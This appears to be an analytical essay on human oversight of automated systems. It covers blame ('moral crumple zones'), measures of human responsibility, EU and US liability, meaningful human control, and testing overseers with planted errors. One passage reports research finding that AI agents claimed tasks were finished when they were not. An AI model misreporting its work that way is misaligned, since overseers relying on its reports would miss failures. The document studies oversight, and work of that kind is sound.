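A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who protects a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a system over which he had little control. Green makes a similar complaint that oversight policies move blame from the people who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

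One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

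Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made things worse, but the information in front of them supported the wrong decision, much as it does for the caseworker whose screen shows an ordinary-looking total for wages. Managers had also left a recurring fault in the pipes unrepaired for weeks and had valve tests done with shortcuts. Elish points out that people who speak of "human error" generally mean the operator's errors, not the designer's.

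At Three Mile Island, the operators intervened when they shouldn't have. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the safety driver of a self-driving Uber test car failed to intervene in time, and the car killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car. Video showed the driver looking down just before the impact, and within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

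This case fits Elish's idea less neatly. There was evidence that the driver had been streaming a television show. If she was, she could have been watching the road instead, and she deserves blame for not doing so. But her fault doesn't reduce Uber's. The company chose to rely on one person to stay alert in a car that mostly drove itself, although research had long shown that people are bad at taking over from automation at the last minute. So even when an operator deserves some of the blame, people can assign it wrongly by not considering who else is at fault.

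Elish doesn't think every operator ends up in this position. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. Its software wrongly reported that it hadn't delivered a dose, so technicians repeated the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests they did so because the technicians had no way to see the fault and because investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. She chose a few famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often operators are unfairly blamed. But the contrast between them suggests that early news coverage is a poor guide to who was at fault.

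Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes how some border police use an algorithm to score airline passengers for the likelihood that they are criminals, then search the people it picks out. Officers may in theory ignore a recommendation. Wagner argues that in practice they have seconds to decide, and that skipping a search would spoil the data the police use to test the algorithm. Officers are still personally liable for mistaken searches, while Wagner found no legal framework for holding the software's developers liable. His evidence that officers follow every recommendation isn't strong, because it comes partly from conversations with people who know the system.

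In Wagner's view, the more liability an operator bears for failure, the more likely it is that the organisation has put her there to absorb it. Heavy liability is not enough to show this on its own, since surgeons bear a great deal of liability and also have a great deal of control. The inference is much more convincing when someone bears heavy liability but has little time, training or information, and Wagner includes all of these among his criteria for recognising a rubber stamp.

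### Who feels responsible, and whom others blame

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how much responsibility overseers feel when a second AI system narrows their choices. They had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten short flight videos. In each, an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. The second system left all six available to some participants. For others it greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

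The correct action remained available throughout the first nine flights. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience one. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Those left with one action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt less able to have prevented or foreseen the crash. Whether participants had two, four or six actions made no significant difference.

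Participants given one action made faster and, as one would expect, better decisions on the earlier flights. They could still have rejected the action, but across all groups people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Rejecting it wouldn't have resolved the situation, and Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice.

On the last flight, however, no participant could have saved the drone. Those with two or more actions available still felt more responsible for the crash than those with fewer. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on the choices they appeared to have. An employer could therefore make an overseer feel responsible by giving her a second button, whether or not it would help. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such choices.

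The experiment is limited because the participants weren't professional overseers and nothing real was at stake. A single statement about being "responsible" is also ambiguous, and some participants may have meant only that they had picked the last action. Participants held the AI about as responsible as its developer, and Faas and colleagues conclude from this that participants treated it as a moral agent. That may be right, but people can hold something responsible without blaming it, as when they say that ice was responsible for a car crash.

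Observers may blame overseers more than overseers blame themselves. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, members of the public judged crashes in cars that partly drove themselves. They put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

Meier, Wylie and Laham offer a possible explanation in *Who's to Blame?*. They asked 628 people in three studies to judge stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. People who think a driver has a duty to stay alert may therefore blame him for failing to do so, however hard that was.

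If this carries over to offices, the wording of a job description could determine who is blamed. Suppose the benefits office requires caseworkers to read every file but gives them time to read only 40%. A caseworker who misses an error in an unread file has broken a rule, and observers who focus on that may blame her more and the system less. The office can adopt this rule without spending anything, and the rule doesn't protect claimants. Someone who has seen the rule but not the caseload may not notice that this is unfair. Judgments about short invented stories are only weak evidence of what a manager or jury would decide after hearing the details for weeks.

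### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer distinguish the duties that come with an operator's role from what she actually contributes to the outcomes. They measure her contribution using entropy, which in information theory is a measure of how unpredictable something is. If Z is the outcome and Y is the system's output, then for a system that simply classifies cases, the human share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

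H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome, −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), summed over the possible outcomes. H(Z | Y) is the average entropy that remains once we know the system's output. The human share is 0 if the output determines the outcome, because no entropy remains, and 1 if the output doesn't help predict the outcome at all.

When 5% of flags are wrong, the caseworker who overrides 30% of wrong flags and 5% of right ones overrides 6.25% of all flags. Suppose the system flags a tenth of all claims and the office pays the rest automatically. Only the flagged claims leave any uncertainty once we know the system's output, so H(Z | Y) is 0.1 × 0.337, or about 0.034 bits. The office stops payment on 9.375% of all claims, so H(Z) is about 0.449 bits. Her share, H(Z | Y) / H(Z), is 0.034 / 0.449, or about 7.5%.

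The table gives the share for her and for some imaginary colleagues with the same system.

| What she does | Flags overridden | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag unread | 0% | 0% |
| Reads every file and agrees with every flag | 0% | 0% |
| Overrides flags that look wrong to her | 6.25% | 7.5% |
| Overrides one flag in sixteen at random | 6.25% | 7.5% |
| Tosses a coin for each flag | 50% | 35% |

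The caseworker who tosses a coin has by far the largest share, though she would be the worst person to have in the job. The share measures how far the outcomes depart from what the system's outputs would predict, not whether she has good reasons for departing from them. The first two caseworkers have the same share, although only one of them did her job. Blame depends on a caseworker's reasons and on what she could have noticed.

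Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful human control requires a person to have some causal share in the outcomes. The second caseworker is a counterexample. She would have overridden a flag if the file had given her reason to, so she is like Frankfurt's driver, who guides his coasting car without touching the controls. If the system made no mistakes that month, her causal share would be zero, but she would have no less control.

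The measure is more useful for warning an organisation that a role may carry little real influence. Douer and Meyer calculate the share for a perfectly rational operator of a weapon system that classifies targets. Her share falls below 20% when the system's sensitivity (d') is more than twice hers. Ignoring the time she needs to act, the share is the same whether the weapon fires only with her approval or fires unless she stops it. Requiring a person's approval can therefore give them as little influence as letting them intervene, when the machine is much better at the task than they are.

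*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes two laboratory experiments in which these predictions correlated strongly with people's actual shares and with how much they felt they had contributed. The exception was people who were poor at the task but had a very good system to help them. They relied on the system too little, which made their share larger than it should have been and their decisions worse.

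Blame usually concerns a single past decision, but the formula can't be applied to one because it needs the pattern of many decisions. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two other measures, one for how much of the information behind a decision came from the person and one for how reasonable the person's choice was.

In their example, a system reports a signal. The report alone would make a signal 72% likely, but the operator has seen strong evidence that there is none. Together, the report and her evidence make a signal 8% likely, so she rejects the report, which turns out to be correct. By their measure she supplied 79% of the information, yet her choice was entirely reasonable, so a person can contribute most to a bad outcome and deserve no blame for it.

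Douer and Meyer warn that holding people responsible for outcomes to which they contributed very little may expose them to unjustified liability and self-blame. That warning is fair for an operator who couldn't have contributed more. But a caseworker who accepts every flag unread so that she can leave early also contributes very little, and contributing so little is part of what she is doing wrong.

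### Who has to pay

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers and deployers but doesn't settle who must compensate someone harmed by an AI system. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make compensation easier to claim, but withdrew it in 2025. According to Wilson and colleagues, the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to describe their systems as having a "human in the loop". They also report criticism that claimants would still have found it very hard to prove what caused their loss.

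The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't negligent, and its liability to the injured person isn't reduced when someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. If a defect in a hospital's software injures a patient, the manufacturer can't pay the patient less by arguing that a doctor should have caught the error.

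This does little to help the benefits claimant. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as a missed benefit payment. She would have to rely mainly on national law to bring a claim against the office, although she might also have a claim under the GDPR because the office used inaccurate data about her.

American courts have divided liability differently. In 2019 a man driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and added $200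 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

Tesla had argued that the driver alone was to blame, since he had his foot on the accelerator and wasn't looking at the road. The jury evidently thought that the driver was seriously at fault but that this didn't excuse the company whose system he was relying on. Its percentages reflect how badly it judged each party to have behaved, and they determine how much each pays. They aren't shares in Douer and Meyer's sense. If the crash required both the driver's inattention and a defect in the car, each was a full cause, and no causal fact would make the split 67 to 33 instead of 50 to 50.

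Under Florida's rules, a company generally pays only its own share of the compensation, so it saves money with every percentage point of blame assigned to the driver. It therefore has a financial reason to make sure there is a person to blame. The EU's new directive weakens that incentive by making the manufacturer liable to the victim for the whole loss.

### In defence of naming someone responsible

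There are good reasons to decide in advance that an overseer will be answerable. People who know they will have to explain their decisions may take more care over them, and those who are harmed need someone who has to respond. Elish accepts that it makes sense to hold people accountable, since a machine can't answer to anyone.

The first reason applies only where more care would help. A caseworker who has stopped reading files that she has time to read has good reason to start again if she may have to explain a wrong suspension. But if her screen hides the wage records, the threat of blame can change how readily she overrides flags without helping her tell which ones are wrong.

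The second reason is strong, but it doesn't support blaming the overseer rather than her employer. A claimant who can't pay her rent needs the money back, and the office can pay it while the caseworker probably can't. The claimant also needs to know what happened. The caseworker can explain why she accepted the flag, but only the office or the provider can explain why the system merged two people's records. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns against adding a person to a decision process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

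Wagner points to aviation for a middle way. An EU regulation on reporting incidents in civil aviation calls for a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for actions or omissions in keeping with their training and experience, but can be punished for gross negligence or wilful violations. Such a rule wouldn't protect the caseworker who skipped files to leave early, but it would protect one who missed an error her training hadn't prepared her for. She could then report her mistake safely, which may be the only way the office finds out that its system confuses people who share a name and a birthday.

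## Arrangements meant to give overseers real control

A just culture would let the caseworker report her mistake but wouldn't help her notice the next one. Several proposals are meant to give people more control over automated systems, but they differ on where guidance control should lie. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven place it in the people and machine together. Others place it in the individual overseer, in decisions made before the system runs, or in the institution that chose the system.

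### People and machine as one mechanism

Fischer's account concerns a process inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by treating an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. They draw on philosophers who think a mind can extend beyond the brain into the tools a person uses. Their two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, adapt the two conditions for guidance control.

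The tracking condition adapts reasons-responsiveness. The system's behaviour must vary with the relevant human reasons and with the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which someone knows a thing only if she would believe it if it were true and wouldn't if it were false. For the benefits system, tracking the facts would mean this:

- If the claimant had undeclared wages, the system would flag her.
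- If she had none, the system wouldn't flag her.

One of their examples is an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The benefits system has a similar fault. It responds to wages recorded under the claimant's name and birthday, which are nearly always the claimant's own but can belong to someone else with the same name and birthday.

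The tracing condition, which adapts ownership, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose the provider's engineer knows that the system matches records by name and birthday, but assumes that caseworkers will catch any mix-ups. The caseworker knows that people will blame her for mix-ups, but thinks the system matches tax numbers. Neither has both kinds of understanding, so if nobody else does, the system fails the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it.

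On this view, an override button that nobody uses isn't a defect, because there may be nothing to override if the system already responds to the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore deny that a person must always approve each attack by an autonomous weapon shortly before it happens, although they thought in 2018 that existing weapons fell short of their conditions. They also point out that changing a system's surroundings can help. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under control on a road without them. The benefits office could likewise require a tax number on every wage record, which might protect claimants better than asking caseworkers to read more carefully.

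The system may track the reasons of designers, lawmakers or anyone else in the chain instead of the overseer's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a self-driving car should follow the public traffic rules rather than its driver's personal interpretation of them. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. If a minister wanted as many suspensions as possible and the software delivered them, it would track her reasons very well, and claimants would be no safer even though they would know whom to blame.

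The philosopher Veluwenkamp has raised a related difficulty. A system should track what people have good reason to do, rather than whatever happens to motivate them. But if a good reason is a reason for everyone, tracking it doesn't settle who controls the system. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come with a person's role. A professor, for example, has reason to make time for her students because she is their supervisor. This reply works well for an office, where managers and caseworkers have different duties. It also implies that if a system tracked the manager's reasons but not the caseworker's, as it could, the manager might have meaningful control while the caseworker had none.

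The software may not always be part of a person's own mechanism. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. The same reasoning seems right for an agency head who chose the software knowing how it works, but it's less plausible for a caseworker who can neither change the software nor refuse to use it.

Counting the software as part of the caseworker's mechanism would also credit her with too much control. A caseworker who accepts every flag unread would then have a mechanism that responds to many kinds of facts about wages, even though only the software responds to them. The composite view is therefore a better test of whether somebody controls the system than of whether the caseworker does.

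### Help that nobody calls on

A debate about Frankfurt cases bears on whether an intervener who does nothing can still add to someone's control. *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual* (Cova, 2014) sets out an argument by the philosopher Neil Levy. Jillian sees a child drowning. She swims well, but her phobia of deep water is stronger than she realises, and she would panic if she tried to reach the child. Without her knowledge, a kind neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain and would calm her fear if she decided to go in. She decides not to, and the child drowns.

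Levy thinks Jillian is responsible for the death, although she wouldn't have been responsible without the surgeon. The surgeon never acted, so his presence must have given her an ability. If an intervener who never acts can add an ability, perhaps one can also take an ability away. Then we can't assume that Jones is as responsible with Black watching him as he would be alone.

Cova replies that Jillian may have gained a possibility rather than an ability. On this view, she is like someone whose phobia keeps her from facing deep water but who carries a potion that would make her able to. She fails to save the child when the surgeon is there, whereas without him she only fails to try, for which she would still deserve blame.

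He also argues that the verdict about Jones doesn't depend on comparing him with a man who acts alone. Cova gave 200 people a story in which a device would have made a guard steal a car if he hadn't decided to on his own. Of the 179 who agreed that the guard couldn't have avoided it, 91% held him responsible. Just over half of the 179 said they hadn't compared the story to a version without the device, and 89% of those still held him responsible. This suggests that people don't reach the verdict through the step Levy attacks, though it doesn't prove the verdict is true.

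Jillian's case matters for overseers whether or not Cova is right about abilities. Suppose the caseworker's screen has a "compare" button that would have shown the two wage records side by side, and she knows about it but doesn't click it. The button played no part in what happened that morning, but she could have used it to find the mistake, so she has less of an excuse than a colleague without the button.

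The surgeon makes a difference to Jillian only because he would have stepped in. Likewise, a caseworker makes the whole office more responsive if she would override a flag when she saw good reason to, even in a week when she overrides nothing. A caseworker who has stopped reading doesn't make it more responsive. An unused override is therefore harmless if the software already tracks the right reasons, and valuable if the overseer would use it when the software doesn't.

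### Sharing the wheel or taking it over

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of dividing steering between a driver and automation. In a simulator, 24 drivers overtook other vehicles on a two-lane road. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. In the other, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. Each participant drove four times in each mode, and every time the automation failed without warning and headed for a motorcyclist.

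Drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations faster when they shared the steering with the machine. They also stayed further from a collision, though this difference was smaller. It seems easier to correct a machine while already steering with it than to start steering when it goes wrong. But the researchers identified drivers' reactions differently in the two modes, which may explain some of the difference in reaction time. They had also told participants to expect faults, and they regard their results as preliminary.

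George and colleagues found that drivers who reacted more slowly tended to feel more in control, after allowing for the steering mode and the other driving measures. They had expected the opposite. Perhaps drivers who felt in control were less watchful, but the experiment can't establish that. An office shouldn't rely on its caseworkers' feeling of control to judge whether they have control.

### What the individual overseer needs

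In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the aim of reducing risk and identify four things an overseer needs to have control. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and what to do about it. The third is self-control, the ability to choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly.

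Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make an overseer morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. The table matches the conditions with Fischer's account and with the parts of the AI Act that Sterz and colleagues connect them to.

| Condition | Nearest part of Fischer's account | AI Act |
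|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The outcome is sensitive to what she does | 14(4)(d) and (e); 26(2) |
| Epistemic access | Receptivity, and the separate knowledge condition | 14(4)(a) and (c), partly (b); 26(2) |
| Self-control | Reactivity | Partly 14(4)(b), (d) and (e) |
| Fitting intentions | None | Almost nothing |

The match is loosest for self-control. Sterz and colleagues say they mean it in the sense of guidance control, but their definition is more demanding and closer to regulative control. The driver with the hidden steering fault has guidance control when he steers right, but he doesn't meet their definition because he couldn't have carried out a decision to go left. The stricter condition suits an overseer, whose job is to change course when necessary, but Fischer would deny that responsibility always requires it.

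The four conditions include no clear counterpart to ownership, since none requires the overseer to see herself as answerable. Sterz and colleagues discuss a feeling of accountability only because it may make her more attentive or more reluctant to override.

A caseworker who sees errors but doesn't care about them lacks only fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer of a university admissions system who deliberately overrides the high rankings of applicants of colour. Conflicting duties can also undermine fitting intentions. A manager who must both invite the best candidates and watch for unfairness may neglect the second task when it interferes with the first. A caseworker with a target for clearing claims faces a similar conflict, which Article 14 does not address.

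Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but not its input. This omission matters for merged records, because the caseworker could correctly interpret the output as a warning about undeclared wages and still not know whose wages they were.

The main weakness of the four conditions is that they don't set a threshold. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is sufficient, because it depends on the context. After any missed error, someone could therefore say that the overseer knew too little. The conditions are more useful for working out what went wrong. For example, if the caseworker missed the merged records because her screen didn't show them, she needs a different screen rather than a talk about motivation.

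### Deciding before the system runs

Nobody can meet these conditions for every action of a fast AI agent, so Baum and colleagues would move much of the oversight into instructions that a person writes in advance and later revises. They call these instructions a "normative agenda". The agenda sets limits, and it also states what the agent is for and which considerations should guide the agent where the rules give no answer.

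They present this as a way of meeting the tracking condition over time. It relies on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between reasons that bear on a single act and longer-term reasons such as plans and commitments. A self-driving car may respond to every reason to brake or change lanes while ignoring its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a professor's email agent may have a good reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript, but after half a dozen such emails, confidential work has spread much further than she would have allowed.

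No one can write a complete list of rules, because good rules have exceptions. The agent might be right to decline requests from journalists, except when the journalist is one of the professor's old collaborators. The professor will discover some exceptions only by looking at what the agent has done. The system must therefore work with reasons and exceptions, keep records that a person can read, and apply her revisions quickly.

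Fischer's account allows for this kind of control. The professor's rules come from her own deliberation, and the agent's actions are a consequence of them. She controls that consequence only if different rules would have led the agent to act differently. Her assistant could test this by changing a rule in a test copy of the agent and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

Such a test would also help with an objection that Baum and colleagues take seriously, that written agendas and inspection records may create an illusion of control. If the agent does the same thing whatever the rules are, nobody is using the rules to guide it, even if the records are complete.

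The philosopher David Shoemaker's work suggests an objection to holding the professor answerable when she wasn't at fault. He thinks a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper, replies that the professor's earlier chance to take precautions was such an opportunity. His reply is convincing for familiar kinds of harm, such as leaked manuscripts, but less convincing if no precaution she could have thought of would have prevented the leak.

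In the benefits office, the manager could instruct the system to suspend a payment over wages only if the tax number on the wage record is the claimant's. She could also have it refer a claim to a person whenever someone else has the claimant's name and birthday. Either rule would have saved the claimant's rent money without depending on a caseworker to notice the problem. But somebody may think of the rule only after the first claimant has lost her payment. The rule also gives control to the manager, so it isn't a reason to hold the caseworker responsible.

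According to Baum and colleagues, oversight in advance is compatible with Article 14. Writing the instructions could be the deployer's duty under Article 26, while the provider would have to design a system that can follow them. If the instructions were bad, or nobody inspected the results, the person in charge is at fault. If the instructions were adequate but the system didn't follow them, the provider is accountable.

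It is doubtful that current agents can be overseen in this way. Baum and colleagues cite live tests by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting a task as finished when it wasn't. An inspector who relied on the agent's own reports would miss that failure. Baum and colleagues conclude that present systems don't meet their requirements and that high-risk uses should wait until they do. They leave open whether going ahead sooner would breach Article 14.

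Their conclusion holds only if there is no other adequate safeguard. An agent that only drafts actions for a person to approve might be acceptable sooner, if the person has time to read the drafts, but it would lose much of its advantage.

### Making agencies produce evidence first

Green would make every government agency wait for evidence before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. The agency would first write a report justifying the algorithm and any human oversight of it. It would then publish the report, and could use the algorithm only if the public, or a body accountable to the public, approved.

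The report has to show that the use shouldn't be banned outright and that the algorithm suits the decision. Green considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can largely make decisions that need little discretion, and too much human involvement may make those decisions worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should make it without the algorithm. In the remaining cases, people should decide, and they should use the algorithm's help only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

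Under this scheme, the benefits office could use reliable software to match the wage records, since that takes little discretion. A person could then decide whether to suspend benefits, since that may require considering hardship.

Green wants agencies to test how well people oversee an algorithm. Members of the public would try the task first, because such experiments are quick and carry little risk. If they did well, the agency would test practitioners. It would keep monitoring them after adopting the algorithm, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities. Green would assume that human oversight doesn't work until an agency shows that it does.

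Green points to existing procedures for public approval. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to publish a report, discuss it at an open meeting and get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology. American federal agencies already have to publish proposed regulations and take comments on them, and he would extend this requirement to algorithms.

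Green illustrates the need for his procedure with a case from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after facial recognition software falsely matched him. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Under Green's procedure, the city would have had to consider that error rate before the police used the system.

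The proposal gives control to the agency leaders who choose the system. A report on how many errors overseers catch can give these leaders a reason not to buy it, and they can recognise that reason and act on it. They also have a better claim to own the result than a caseworker who signs a statement about software she didn't choose.

The obvious drawback is time. To test whether a new screen raises the share of planted errors its caseworkers catch from 30% to 50%, an agency would need about 90 planted errors with each screen to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference, by the usual statistical conventions. Designing the test, running it and holding public hearings could easily take months. A national agency can manage this, but a small town's benefits office may have nobody who knows how to run an experiment. Offices could share their results, though Green notes that how staff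 respond to an algorithm depends on local details and can change over time.

Delaying a system that would have helped also does harm. The risk scores in Grimon and Mills's trial seem to have protected children from injury, so a county that spent a year gathering evidence about a similar tool might have left some children worse off. Green's presumption against adoption is most reasonable where the existing process works well enough and the new system could do serious harm.

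A council could approve a useless arrangement, so public approval isn't evidence that caseworkers catch errors. Good oversight also doesn't make every system acceptable. Green thinks some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be unjust even if overseers corrected every mistake.

### What practical measures do to detection and speed

Airports plant known errors in screeners' ordinary work. Software adds a fictional weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and, after the screener responds, tells her that the weapon wasn't real. This gives her practice and feedback, and shows her employer how often she spots the planted weapons. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who encounter a system's errors in training can get better at recognising them later.

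Another measure is to have people judge a case before they see the system's output, because someone who sees a high risk score first tends to notice whatever fits it. According to Sterz and colleagues, making users think about the case first seems to partly counter this effect, although users then like the system less. Green also considers the method promising.

Hiding whether the system flagged a claim would be awkward in the benefits office, because the caseworker sees only flagged claims. The office would have to mix in unflagged ones. If they made up half her files, the sixteen she can check in a morning would include only eight of her forty flags. Even if she caught every error in those eight, her hit rate would be 20%, compared with 30% now. She might find some fraud that the system had missed, but the wrongly flagged claimants would be worse off unless the office hired more staff.

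Having a second reviewer check each file has a similar drawback. Suppose two caseworkers have eighty flags between them and time for sixteen checks each, and each usually catches three errors in four. If they check different files, they cover 40% of the flags and find 30% of all the errors. If they check the same sixteen files, they cover only 20% of the flags. Assuming that each is equally likely to catch an error the other has missed, they would together catch about 94% of the errors in those files, but only 19% of the total. Without extra staff, the second review slows the work and lowers the share of errors caught. If the screen hides merged records from both caseworkers, a second review can't help with those records.

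Requiring two reviewers to agree is more useful for preventing bad overrides. In every thousand flags, the caseworker with the 30% hit rate corrects 15 errors and introduces 47.5 new ones. If each override also needed the agreement of a second, independent caseworker with the same rates, the two would correct 4.5 errors and introduce about 2.4. They would correct slightly more errors than they introduced, but would leave most of the original errors in place.

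Choosing the right files to check may help more than checking each file twice. Suppose 80% of the wrong flags concern claimants who share a name and birthday with someone else, and the office gets sixteen flags on such claimants in a typical morning. A caseworker who checks those first would catch 60% of all errors instead of 30%, in the same time. Choosing files this way requires knowing where the system tends to go wrong, which gives the office another reason to find out.

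In some designs, the system determines which cases a person sees. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of possible answers, chosen so that the set contains the right one with a fixed probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people make more accurate decisions when they can choose only from the set. The method depends on the system proposing more than one answer when a case needs human judgment. A merged record may produce only one answer, so the system would probably suspend the payment without human review.

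There is less evidence for interfaces built around the overseer's work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with people from computer science and psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for points that the AI was likely to have awarded wrongly, or concentrated on borderline grades. Some also liked to pick tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though these tests are unlikely to contain most of the errors.

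Participants wanted to understand their role and the AI's reasoning, to contribute something that mattered, and to talk to other overseers. They then designed interfaces on paper. The exercise can help show how to keep overseers motivated, which may protect their intentions, but paper designs can't show whether overseers would catch more errors. Han and colleagues' test of X-ray cards came closer to showing that, but the extra time readers spent looking is a drawback and may not have improved their diagnoses.

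### What an authority could measure

To test whether oversight at the benefits office is effective, an authority could begin by planting errors. AESIA would keep planted errors out of live use, but if the false flags concern fictional claimants, no real payment would be stopped. Caseworkers would review them among their ordinary flags, with their usual screens and caseload, without knowing which were planted.

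If staff caught 30 of 100 planted errors spread among them, their true detection rate would probably be between about 21% and 40%. If caseworkers spent fifteen minutes on each planted flag, the test would take 25 hours of their time. It should continue in small batches all year, because people may look more carefully when they expect planted errors and may stop doing so when the test ends.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so the authority should also have independent investigators examine real flags. They could check every override and a random sample of accepted flags. For the caseworker who handles 1,000 flags, they would check about 62 overrides, and a sample of 200 accepted flags would include seven or eight wrong ones. These checks would measure her false-alarm rate quite well, but would only narrow her hit rate to between about 20% and 60%. Planted errors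 measure the hit rate more precisely, and the real flags help check whether the planted errors were realistic.

The authority would then have to decide how well the overseers must perform. A reasonable minimum is that their decisions produce better results than accepting every flag would. To apply this standard, the authority would have to decide publicly how much worse it is to stop an honest claimant's payment than to let a fraudulent one continue. Claimants might reasonably want a higher standard, since overseers could meet this minimum and still miss most of the errors that affect them.

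The authority should also record what share of correct overrides are still in force a week later and whether the claimants received their money, because hit rates alone don't measure whether an override lasts. It could use the system's logs to find out what share of flagged files caseworkers opened and for how long. If few files are open long enough for a real check, the office could give half its staff more time for a month and see whether they catch more of the planted errors.

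It should report the results separately for each kind of error. If caseworkers catch most of the planted outdated addresses but none of the merged records, the authority should ask the provider for a better screen before asking the office for more training.
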